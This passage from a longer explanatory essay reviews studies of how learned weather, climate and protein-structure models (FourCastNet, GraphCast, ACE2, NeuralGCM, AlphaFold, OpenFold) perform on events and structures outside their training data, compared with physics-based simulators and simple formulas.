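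The historical record also ends at its strongest storm, but very few storms come close to that limit, so a network has few examples that suggest strengthening stops there. In the experiment, the cutoff fell within a range of pressures that storms often reach. Some of the networks' failure may therefore reflect a misleading sample rather than an inability to extrapolate from a fair one.

### Extension and transfer

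The reduced data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues removed samples only for low pressure within 30 degrees of the equator, and storms outside the tropics often reach such pressures. But those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The relationship between pressure and wind also differs. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, whereas at higher latitudes very low pressure often occurs with weak wind. The network was therefore trained on pressures such as 970 hPa, but not on the atmospheric conditions that accompany them in a tropical cyclone.

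Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped much more. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for all 13 test storms there, and did about as well as the fully trained networks for 3 of them. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also clearly beat those trained without any strong storms. But that comparison has only four test storms, and it was an easier test because the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the samples with strong storms, compared with 51% for the western Pacific.

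Sun and colleagues found this recovery surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, for example through the shape of the land, so a network could have learned separate patterns for each ocean. They suggest the network fell short of the fully trained version because it had fewer strong storms to learn from.

These results support a distinction between extension and transfer, which Sun and colleagues call "extrapolation" and "translocation". In extension, a model forecasts strong events after learning only from weaker ones. In transfer, it learns from equally strong and physically similar events elsewhere. FourCastNet could transfer between oceans but could hardly extend.

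An event that is unprecedented in one region can still be close to the training data, because a learned model can transfer what it learned from similar events elsewhere. This may partly explain why learned ensembles did well on many local heat records. To find where legible models start to predict better than learned ones, a test needs events that are unprecedented everywhere.

### Dubai's rain in 2024

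The rain in Dubai on 16 April 2024 is a second case. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's rain, and 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station in the country. ERA5 shows less because it averages over large areas. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the peak is 60 mm in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km square around the city. The ERA5 maximum for this square from 1979 to 2021 was 33 mm.

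GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead, both above anything in the local training data. AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, also forecast the storm well. FuXi had the right timing and location, but its five-day forecast reached only about 25 mm.

The wind from the south and the humidity were each near the top of Dubai's historical range, but neither was unprecedented. Together, however, they carried more moisture northwards over Dubai than at any earlier time in ERA5. The training data still contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain and moisture transport.

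To test whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, Sun and colleagues trained it further on data from 2008 to 2017, with the rain in similar storms elsewhere capped at 30 mm per 12 hours and the data around Dubai unchanged. The forecast peak for April 2024 dropped from 55 mm to slightly above 30 mm. It should not have changed if GraphCast had extended a pattern from Dubai's own weaker storms. The retrained GraphCast still predicted the storm's circulation correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

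This is good evidence that rain in other places shaped the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extend from weak storms to strong ones, because the altered data still included powerful storms, with their rainfall capped at falsely low values. Almost any model fitted to this data would learn that rainfall never exceeds about 30 mm.

Sun and colleagues also measured which inputs affect GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai, and found some influence from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that GraphCast can apply what it learns in one region to another. Such transfer could happen more simply through the weights GraphCast shares between regions, since training on a storm over Florida also changes its forecasts for Dubai.

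GraphCast did worse on storms that were extreme by global standards. Sun and colleagues took the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, so the shortfall was not caused by extrapolating beyond the training data.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Heavy rain falls in small areas, so a network that smooths out detail loses the peaks. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai support this explanation. Its forecast peaked at 44 mm one day ahead, well above the local training maximum, but at about 25 mm five days ahead. The storm was equally rare in both forecasts, so rarity can't explain the difference. The lower peak could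 come from greater uncertainty at five days, which makes a network trained on squared error average over more possible positions for the rain.

The Dubai study notes ECMWF's finding that its physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately, but doesn't compare learned models with a simulator.

### A law that both good and bad forecasts broke

Sun and colleagues also checked whether FourCastNet's cyclones obeyed gradient-wind balance, a compact law that relates a storm's winds to its pressure. Air in a cyclone moves in circles around the centre. The pressure difference pushes it inwards, while the centrifugal force and, in a normal cyclone, the Coriolis force (an apparent sideways force due to the earth's rotation) push it outwards. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where friction matters, these forces nearly cancel when one averages around the storm:

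g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity, f measures the strength of the Coriolis effect at the storm's latitude, and Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure. This surface dips towards the centre, and its slope ∂Z/∂r measures the inward push.

At a latitude of 20 degrees, a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre gives a V²/r of 0.05 m/s² and an fV of about 0.0025 m/s². The surface must therefore rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre away from the centre. A forecast with that wind and a much gentler slope would be physically inconsistent.

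In ERA5, which a physics-based simulator helped produce, the balance held at all distances from the centres of the 20 storms. In FourCastNet's forecasts, it broke down within about 200 km of the centre. The forecast pressure field implied a peak wind of about the right strength but too far from the centre.

The fully trained networks broke the balance about as badly as those trained without strong storms, even though they forecast the strengthening of the storms far better. Like the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law of force, they made useful predictions without satisfying the relation behind them. Checking forecasts against the balance would therefore have found faults in good and bad ones alike, and would not have shown which network was about to miss a Category 5 storm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples caused the failure, and that forcing a network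 to obey the balance might not fix it.

### Good locations and weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) benchmarks newer learned ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. It compares GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. It also compares FGN, whose forecasts Google DeepMind publishes as WeatherNext 2, and an operational version of GenCast with the same ECMWF ensemble on 53 storms from 2025. Each forecast began about 12 hours before the first wind report for the storm and ran for 15 days.

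To score locations, they turned the positions an ensemble's members predicted into a smooth probability density p and averaged −log p over the storm's observed positions. A lower score means the ensemble gave more probability to where the storm actually was.

| Years and model | Mean location score | Storms located better than by ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023: GenCast | 13.31 | 68% |
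| 2021–2023: FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | 58% |
| 2021–2023: ECMWF's ensemble | 13.49 | |
| 2025: FGN | 12.13 | about 90% |
| 2025: GenCast, operational version | 12.55 | 78% |
| 2025: ECMWF's ensemble | 13.06 | |

*Results from Chalumeau and colleagues, for the 106 storms from 2021–2023 and the 41 from 2025 that enough members of every ensemble predicted.*

Because the score is logarithmic, FGN's lead of 0.93 in 2025 means it typically gave the observed position about 2.5 times the probability density that ECMWF's ensemble did. ECMWF's ensemble also had the worst average location score in every category of storm that year. Results were less uniform in 2021–2023, when FourCastNet 3's scores got steadily worse as storms got stronger, while ECMWF's were worst for Category 2 and improved for stronger storms.

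The score covers only ensemble members that predicted the storm, and the benchmark includes only storms that happened, so false alarms aren't counted. The tests on observed records have the same weakness. Physics-based models have also done better in other comparisons. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench (2026), a benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the learned ensembles tested.

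However, FGN and GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak, while those from ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Messori and colleagues describe the same pattern for Hurricane Helene in 2024, when three learned models matched an American simulator on the track but underestimated the winds. The 2025 learned ensembles were also too narrow, as the true wind speed fell outside the range of all their members too often.

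These weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5's peak winds are even weaker than the learned models' forecasts, and the models' storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses. The reference for 2025 was also one of those analyses, which probably favours ECMWF's ensemble. Messori and colleagues note that rankings on cyclone intensity can reverse when researchers switch from ERA5 to best-track data, which estimate each storm's actual position and strength.

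Despite the weak winds, the learned models had a realistic relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's highest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analysis. This is consistent with the broken balance in FourCastNet, because rank correlation measures only whether storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds. A model can match it with the wrong wind speed at every pressure.

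The most important problem for the reversal claim is that the benchmark did not test extension, because the models' training data contained decades of hurricanes, including the strong ones. Predicting a storm's location also requires less extension than predicting its strength, because the large-scale winds that steer it are not rare. FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms predicted tracks as well as the fully trained ones. FGN may therefore still fail to extend to stronger storms, even though it predicted locations well.

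### No legible model in the experiment

Sun and colleagues retrained only FourCastNet, a 2022 design that takes much less compute to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. They speculate that other learned weather models have the same limitation, because those models learn in much the same way. They did not retrain an ensemble model such as GenCast or FGN.

They also did not test a legible model with the same data withheld, so the experiment measures E_B(d) but not G(d). For a simulator, a fair test would retune its parameterizations without any data on strong cyclones and then run it on the same 20 storms. The equations of motion would stay the same, but the approximations for how the sea heats and slows the air above it might be wrong in extreme winds if modellers had tuned them only to moderate ones.

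Kerry Emanuel's theory of potential intensity is a compact law for a cyclone's strength. It treats the storm as a heat engine and derives the strongest wind it could sustain from the temperature of the sea and the state of the air above. The derivation doesn't need a record of strong storms, so in principle it could still work if they were removed from the data. But it gives only an upper limit, which most storms never reach. Predicting that Lee would strengthen on a particular day would require a formula for how fast storms intensify. A formula fitted to data in which no storm crosses 988 hPa could be wrong for the same reason as the network.

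## Learned models in a warmer climate

The cyclone experiments removed one kind of event and left the rest of the climate as it was. Global warming changes ordinary weather too. Suppose daily temperatures in a town follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 K (the same as 4 °C), and warming shifts the whole curve up by 2 K. The share of days at least 8 K above the old average roughly triples, from 2.3% to 6.7%, and the share of days warmer than the old average rises from 50% to 69%. A forecaster who misses the shift will be off by about 2 K on ordinary days as well as in heatwaves.

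In a warmer climate, most days in a given town still fall within its old temperature range, and for hotter days a learned model can use what it learned from warmer towns. The training data has less precedent for the state of the planet as a whole. In the historical record, cooler water elsewhere usually offsets an unusually warm patch of ocean, whereas in a warmer climate the seas are warmer almost everywhere at once. For the hottest parts of the tropics, there is also no hotter ocean for a model to learn from.

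### Winters that come out too cold

Enough warming has already happened to test for this error. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared learned models' December to February land temperatures with ERA5, excluding Greenland and Antarctica. They tested Pangu-Weather and a later version of FourCastNet on the winters from 2020 to 2025. The models' training data end in 2017 and 2015, respectively, and the midpoint of those data is about 25 years before the test winters.

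| Error in K | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All days, 2 days ahead | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| All days, 9 days ahead | −0.45 | −0.07 |
| Hottest 10%, 9 days ahead | −0.91 | −0.34 |
| Coldest 10%, 9 days ahead | about 0 | +0.12 |

*Results from Landsberg and Barnes. Negative numbers mean that the forecasts were too cold.*

Overall, the forecasts looked most like winters from 15 to 20 years earlier. This is odd, because each forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere, which already includes the warming. A forecast that just repeats the temperature from nine days before has almost no such lag. Part of the error may arise because the forecasts started from American analyses, while the models were trained on ERA5.

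Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the errors are largest on hot days because the training data contain too few examples of modern heat. A simpler explanation for the nine-day errors is that the models average over possible outcomes, which also weakens their forecasts of records. If FourCastNet is 0.45 K too cold on all days, and averaging cools the hottest days by another 0.45 K and warms the coldest by the same amount, its forecasts will be 0.9 K too cold on the hottest days and correct on the coldest. This is almost exactly what Landsberg and Barnes found. Pangu-Weather's errors are smaller but follow the same pattern. Averaging may therefore explain why the errors are largest on the hottest days, though not why the forecasts are too cold overall.

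The third model they tested, ACE2, simulates decades of climate instead of next week's weather. It is a neural network with 450 million parameters that steps the simulated atmosphere forward six hours at a time (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, *ACE2*, 2024). It takes sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) as inputs, and it conserves the total mass of dry air and moisture exactly.

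ACE2 was trained on ERA5 data for 1940 to 1995, 2011 to 2019, and 2021 to 2022. Landsberg and Barnes ran it five times through the whole period and examined 1996 to 2010, which was not in the training data. Its winters over land were 0.35 K too cold on average. The bias was largest in North America, Europe and Russia, where winters have warmed most, and the simulated climate of the eastern United States resembled the region's real climate about 30 years earlier. Unlike the weather models, ACE2 did worst on the coldest days. This also matches the pattern of past warming, because the coldest winter days have warmed faster than the hottest over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

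ACE2 had trained on the still warmer years after 2010, so this isn't extrapolation to a climate warmer than any in its training data. Its predictions seem to lean towards the middle of its training period, around 1975. Landsberg and Barnes didn't run a physics-based simulator through the same winters, so their results show an error in the black boxes but not whether a simulator would have done better.

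### Trends since 1981

The learned models did rather well in a direct comparison on past warming. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) tested ACE2 and NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google. NeuralGCM has a dynamical core that solves the equations of large-scale air motion, as a simulator does, but it uses a neural network in place of all the parameterizations.

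The team ran each model 37 times with the observed sea temperatures and calculated regional trends from 1981 to 2014. They counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value fell within the middle 90% of a model's runs. They compared the results with those from a large collection of physics-based models, also run with observed sea temperatures.

| Trend | Physics-based models | ACE2 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
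| Warming high above the tropics | too strong | captured | captured |
| Hottest day of the year, western Europe | captured | captured | captured |
| Hottest day of the year, US Midwest | too strong | missed | captured |
| Hottest day of the year, US Southwest | captured | missed | missed |
| Drying, US Southwest | missed | missed | missed |
| Drying, southern South America | missed | captured | missed |

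*Selected results from Rucker and colleagues.*

A group of models meets the criterion more easily when its runs vary widely, and the physics-based group pools dozens of different models, so its failures are quite informative. Earlier work had linked the excess warming above the tropics to how simulators parameterize rising moist air, a process that ACE2 and NeuralGCM both learn from data instead. ACE2 also matched the warming at different heights in the northern midlatitudes better than NeuralGCM did, although only NeuralGCM has equations of motion.

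Rucker and colleagues stress that this is an in-distribution test. Most of the years were in the training data, the models were both trained on ERA5 and evaluated against it, and the prescribed sea temperatures already contained much of the warming. They say the test can't show how the models would respond to seas 2 to 4 K warmer.

### Seas 2 K warmer

In a standard experiment on how the atmosphere responds to warming, climate scientists raise the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere, leave CO₂ unchanged, and let the atmosphere adjust. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle for ten years with and without a 2 K increase. cBottle, a generative model from NVIDIA, produces a plausible atmosphere for given sea temperatures without stepping forward from an earlier state. Zhang and Merlis used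 AM4, a physics-based model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, as the reference.

| | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | none, but tuned | ERA5, 2001–2018 | ERA5, 1940–2022 with gaps | ERA5, 1980–2017 |
| Land | warms more than the sea | warms more than the sea | partly warms, partly cools | warms too little |
| Air high above the tropics | warms more than the surface | warms more than the surface | warms about as much as the surface | warms about as much as the surface |
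| Heaviest tropical rain, change per K | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |
| Energy balance | loses more energy | not available | loses slightly more energy | gains energy |

*Responses to a 2 K warming of the sea surface, from Zhang and Merlis.*

ACE2's cooling over land is a serious error. Simulators consistently show land warming more than the sea, and the reason is well understood. Winds even out temperature differences high in the atmosphere, so the air there warms by similar amounts over land and sea. Over the sea, extra moisture makes the warming stronger at that height than at the surface. Dry land lacks much of that moisture, so its surface has to warm more than the sea's for the same warming above.

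cBottle has a different problem. After the warming, its planet absorbs more energy than it emits, so a real ocean would keep heating up without limit. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only a patch of sea, cBottle responded in a stable way. They point out that warm patches resemble events in the training data, such as El Niño, while uniform warming doesn't. This supports the idea that the unfamiliar part of a warmer climate is the combination of warm seas, more than the temperature of any one of them.

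The learned models predicted changes in rainfall surprisingly well. Global rainfall increased by roughly 3% per degree of warming in all the models, and ACE2 and NeuralGCM made wet regions wetter and dry ones drier, as AM4 did. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from today's climate, where warm air already holds more moisture than cold air and moist air produces more rain.

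The good total may hide errors that cancel. Rain in the tropics is weak until the column of air above a place contains about 50 mm of water, then increases steeply. This threshold rises in a warmer climate, but in some of the learned models it rose too little, which tends to give too much rain. All of the learned models also increased the rain in the moistest air by less than AM4 did, which gives too little rain. These errors might not still cancel at 4 K.

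NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 overall. Zhang and Merlis credit its dynamical core but acknowledge that its training also differs. However, NeuralGCM warmed the poles too little and cooled the stratosphere too much. It also became unstable with the sea temperatures used for ACE2, so they gave it a different baseline. They used air temperature at a fixed pressure near the ground because NeuralGCM doesn't output the usual surface temperature.

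ACE2 reproduced many past trends as well as NeuralGCM or better, but did clearly worse in a warmer world. This is the pattern one would expect if equations of motion matter more outside the training regime, although the two tests measured different things, so they don't show a clean reversal. The comparison gives little evidence about legibility, since a neural network computes everything in NeuralGCM that the equations don't cover.

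### Separating the sea from CO₂

One explanation for ACE2's error is that sea temperature and CO₂ rose together throughout its training data, so the data don't reveal their separate effects. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, tested this by training versions of ACE2 on the output of SHiELD, a physics-based simulator. SHiELD can simulate any combination of sea temperature and CO₂, and its output serves as the truth against which ACE2's predictions are checked.

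The older version, trained on simulated history, predicted that the land would cool when researchers warmed the sea by 4 K. When they held CO₂ at its 1979 level and used the real history of sea temperatures, the predicted global temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. The model had learned to predict from CO₂ much of the warming that it should have predicted from the sea.

Clark and colleagues then ran nine new simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 K per year for five years while CO₂ jumped around at random. Every 30 days, they set the concentration to

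X = 2ⁿX₀,

where n is a random number between −2 and 2 and X₀ is one, two or four times the present level. They trained one model on 90 simulated years that included 30 years of this data, and a comparison model on 90 years without it. Both also learned from simulations of stable climates with up to four times the present CO₂.

The model trained with the random simulations reproduced SHiELD's response to a 4 K warming with a typical error of 0.22 K. The comparison model did better than the older version but still made large errors. Forcing the models to conserve energy made no robust difference in this test. When CO₂ was suddenly quadrupled, conserving energy helped somewhat if the training data lacked the random simulations, but not enough to give a realistic response. An earlier version had jumped almost at once to the climate that SHiELD's atmosphere approaches slowly as the ocean warms.

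The repair worked by moving the edge of the training regime. The new simulations go up to 5 K of sea warming, so a 4 K test now lies inside their range. The comparison shows that a black box can learn separate causes if the data separate them, without anyone writing a formula. But only simulators can provide such data, because nobody can change the sea and the CO₂ of the real planet independently. (Researchers have also proposed rescaling a model's inputs so that warm conditions look familiar.)

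Correlated inputs probably aren't the whole explanation, though. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint comparison of eight learned and hybrid models. The models were barred from using CO₂ because a model can infer the date from the steady rise in CO₂ and memorize when particular events happened. All eight learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014. They simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated past warming. Their predictions diverged when the seas were 2 or 4 K warmer.

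*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same runs that ACE2.1, the entry based on ACE2, still simulated cooler air over much of the world's land when the sea warmed by 2 K, as did cBottle. ACE2.1 had no CO₂ input, so its cooling can't have come from one. Among the five models in the paper's main analysis, the variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.69 K² for 2015 to 2024 and 1.42 K² with the warmer sea.

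A learned model's design also affects its response. Clark and colleagues note that two other learned models in the comparison, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM, responded more realistically than ACE2.1 after the same kind of training. Neither has a dynamical core, so a learned model can do better than ACE2 without built-in equations of motion.

### One coefficient for each place

Some questions about a warmer climate have a far simpler answer than a network with 450 million parameters. Linear pattern scaling predicts the warming of a place from the warming of the planet:

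ΔT_local = b × ΔT_global,

where b is a fixed coefficient for that place. If b is 1.5 and the planet warms by 3 K, the place warms by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 K. Scientists usually estimate b by fitting a line to the output of a climate simulator. A world map with cells one degree wide needs 64,800 coefficients, so the whole map is hardly compact, but each prediction uses just one of them and anybody can check it.

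In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens and colleagues (2024) compared a linear method of this kind with ClimaX, a neural network with 100 million parameters. They used ClimateBench, a benchmark in which models predict a simulator's regional results from emissions. The linear method was more accurate on three of the four variables, including surface temperature and, more surprisingly, precipitation.

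Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the deep models had partly fitted noise. Two runs of a simulator with the same emissions produce different weather, and the benchmark averaged only three runs for each emissions pathway. They built a new version of the benchmark from averages of 50 runs, which should leave about a quarter as much noise. The linear method still did better on temperature, but a deep-learning method could now beat it on precipitation. The original precipitation result had therefore depended heavily on noisy data.

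ClimateBench trains models on low and high emissions and tests them on a scenario in between, so it compares them largely within the range of their training data. For temperature, the simple formula was already more accurate within that range, so this is also not a case of a formula overtaking learned models only in a warmer climate.

Simulators also account for some of the line's success. If b comes from simulations of a world 4 or 5 K warmer, a prediction for 3 K is within the range of the data. A line fitted only to weather records would have to extrapolate. Land has warmed faster than the global average in those records, so such a line would at least predict warming over most land, where ACE2 predicted a mixture of warming and cooling. But Zhang and Merlis didn't test such a line, and their experiment warms the sea without adding CO₂, a situation for which people don't usually estimate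 b.

The linear relation between local and global warming fails when the process behind the local warming changes. Suppose a coast warms by 3 K for every degree of global warming while the nearby sea ice retreats, because dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice. The ice is gone once the planet has warmed by 2 K, and after that the coast warms by only 1.2 K per degree. At 3 K of global warming, the coast has warmed by 3 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 = 7.2 K, while the original line predicts 9 K. The line explicitly assumes a constant rate of local warming, but the earlier data don't show when the ice will run out and the rate will change.

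The coefficient can also depend on why and how fast the planet warms. Pollution particles cool some regions much more than others, so two futures with the same global temperature can have different local temperatures. After a sudden increase in CO₂, land warms sooner than the ocean, and the ratio between local and global warming changes as the ocean catches up.

### How much warming the simulators predict

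Pattern scaling needs a value for global warming, and the physics-based models that supply it disagree widely. In CMIP6, the most recent completed round of the international model comparison, doubling CO₂ eventually warmed the planet by 1.8 to 5.6 K, depending on the model. For a place with b = 1.5, local warming would then range from 2.7 to 8.4 K.

A compact formula shows where the disagreement comes from:

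ΔT = F/λ.

The formula ΔT = F/λ gives the eventual warming from doubled CO₂. F is the extra energy that doubled CO₂ traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre, and λ is the net extra energy that the planet sheds for each degree of warming. The formula gives 1.8 K with λ = 2.2 and 5.6 K with λ = 0.7. Nearly everyone accepts the formula, and the models differ much less on F than on λ. Much of the difference in λ comes from clouds, which can reflect more or less sunlight as the climate warms. Each model represents clouds with its own parameterizations.

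We can read the equation without knowing the value of λ, which may not even be constant. In *Global and regional climate feedbacks in response to uniform warming and cooling*, Ringer, Bodas-Salcedo and Webb raised and lowered sea temperatures by 4 K in nine physics-based models. In all nine, the planet's energy loss changed less per degree of warming than per degree of cooling, mainly because of water vapour in the tropics. Someone who estimated λ from a colder climate and treated it as fixed would therefore predict too little warming.

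Physics-based models also make errors in simulating the observed climate. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025), a study of ACE2's radiation, notes that they simulate cloud processes poorly and do not reproduce the observed patterns of surface warming. In the comparison by Landsberg and colleagues, five physics-based models had larger biases against ERA5 for 1979 to 2014 than the learned models did. The variance between the physics-based models in monthly land temperature was 2.18 K², compared with 0.73 K² for the learned models. Some of the learned models' agreement is unsurprising, since they all trained on ERA5, and models that agree can share the same error.

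No observations of the future exist to decide between them. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used measured warming, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes to narrow the likely range of warming from a doubling of CO₂ to between 2.5 and 4 K. But none of this evidence directly tests a model on the climate of 2100.

Researchers have to judge learned models against simulators, and some of those judgements are more certain than others. ACE2's cooling over land is almost certainly wrong, because it contradicts both a mechanism that scientists understand and the faster warming of land that they have measured. Its weak response in outgoing radiation is harder to judge, because physics-based models give different results for clouds. Similarly, the 0.22 K error of Clark and colleagues' best model is its difference from SHiELD, and nobody knows how far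 SHiELD's response is from the real atmosphere's.

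## Protein structure predictors on new folds and other conformations

Experimenters publish new protein structures every week, so structure predictions can be checked now, unlike predictions for the climate of 2100. A structure predictor's training data end on a known date, and anyone can test it on structures that appeared later. Researchers have also retrained predictors with whole groups of shapes left out, much as Sun and colleagues retrained a weather network without strong cyclones.

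A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into the shape its function depends on. Two local patterns recur in most of these shapes: the alpha helix, where the chain coils like a spring, and the beta sheet, where stretches of chain lie side by side. A protein's fold is the overall arrangement of its chain in space. Many proteins also move between several shapes, or conformations, for example when they bind another molecule.

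### What AlphaFold takes in

AlphaFold2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's structure in atomic detail from its sequence, the order of its amino acids. Its input usually also includes an alignment of the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other organisms, with matching positions in the same column.

The alignment contains evidence about which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other and the protein may become unstable. A second mutation that makes the other one positive restores the attraction. Surviving relatives therefore tend to have both mutations or neither, so columns 20 and 85 change together. About 98% of such coupled pairs are close in space, according to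 Lee and Porter (2026) in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*.

These clues also work for new folds, because two touching positions can evolve together whatever the shape of the rest of the protein. Enough such pairs leave few possible shapes, much as a list of distances between towns leaves few possible maps. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenFold* that some early methods based on this idea needed no measured structures.

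AlphaFold2 turns the alignment into a table of the probable distances between each pair of amino acids, then turns the table into coordinates. It normally refines the result by feeding it back in several times, which is called recycling. The network has about 93 million parameters, so it is a black box, even though the idea behind the alignment is easy to explain. AlphaFold3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind DNA, drugs and other molecules.

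### Training without whole groups of folds

Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold2 that anyone can retrain. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy in about 3% of the full training time, so they could train it many times on reduced data.

They used CATH, a catalogue of protein domains (the compact units that make up proteins), to choose what to leave out. CATH divides domains into classes by their proportions of helix and sheet, then into architectures by how these pieces are arranged in space, and then into topologies by how the chain connects them. The data contained about 440,000 domains in 4 classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

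In one experiment, researchers removed 100 topologies from the training data and tested OpenFold on one protein from each. In another, they removed five architectures and tested it on 20 proteins from each. They then repeated both experiments with only a fraction of the remaining topologies or architectures in the training data. None of the networks received as input the known structures of related proteins, which could have revealed the missing shapes.

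The accuracy measure compares distances between nearby parts of the chain in the predicted and measured structures, and 1 is a perfect score. Trained on only 5% of the topologies, about 2,000 protein chains, OpenFold scored nearly 0.6 on topologies absent from its training data. A network trained on a single architecture also peaked near 0.6 on the five architectures left out of its training data. For comparison, the first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 when it won the 2018 round of CASP, a competition on newly solved structures. However, it was tested on different proteins and had been trained on more than 100,000 chains.

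To compare the networks with one another, Ahdritz and colleagues also ran them on a common set of nearly 200 recently released proteins.

| Share of the remaining groups used | Grouped by topology | Grouped by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

*Accuracy on recent proteins, from Ahdritz and colleagues. "100%" means every group except those held back for testing.*

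Accuracy fell gradually as the training data became less varied, with no sharp limit like the one near 980 hPa in the cyclone forecasts. Variety mattered more than quantity. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random.

A new topology is a new combination of familiar helices, sheets and turns, and the alignment gives clues to how they fit together. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that OpenFold learns mainly from such local patterns, which would explain why it doesn't need examples of the complete fold.

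In their third experiment, they trained one network almost entirely on helical proteins and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on domains that contain helices and sheets. On the common set of recent proteins they scored 0.69 and 0.71, compared with a peak of 0.83 for a longer run on the full data. The helix-trained network failed to form proper sheets in a human protein that consists mostly of them, and wrongly put a small helix in one part of it. Each network had still seen a little of the other structure in training.

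Tests on structures released after the training cutoff give similar results. *OpenProteinSet* reports scores on 90 domains from the 2022 round of CASP, where OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold2 74.6. OpenFold had no visible advantage, although its training data ran to December 2021 and AlphaFold2's only to April 2018. These scores are weaker evidence about new folds than the withholding experiments, because a recently released structure can have a known fold.

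AlphaFold2 has more trouble with proteins that have few known relatives, because a handful of sequences can't show which columns of the alignment change together. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* warns that accuracy may fall when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. A protein with a new fold and thousands of relatives may therefore be easier to predict than one with a common fold and only five relatives. A law of folding would be most useful for proteins with few known relatives, since the forces on a chain don't depend on how many relatives biologists have sequenced.

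### One sequence, two folds

An alignment is less helpful when the same protein has two quite different structures. One end of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes a cell reads, forms a pair of helices while the protein is inactive and refolds into a sheet when RfaH binds to its target. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds in a similar way.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 proteins that switch between two folds, both known from experiments. All 92 pairs of structures were probably in the training data of the AlphaFold2 version they used, and 78 were probably in AlphaFold3's. They counted a method as successful on a protein if its predictions included a good match to each of the two structures in the region that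 switches.

| Method | Both structures found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, single chains | 11 |
| AlphaFold2, version for protein complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which uses small groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

*Results from Chakravarty and colleagues.*

The combined success rate of 35% is generous, because a single good match among more than 280,000 predictions was enough to count as a success. Missing information can't explain all the failures. An earlier analysis had found correlated mutations for both folds in 56 of the proteins, but the AlphaFold2 methods still missed one of the folds in 35 of those.

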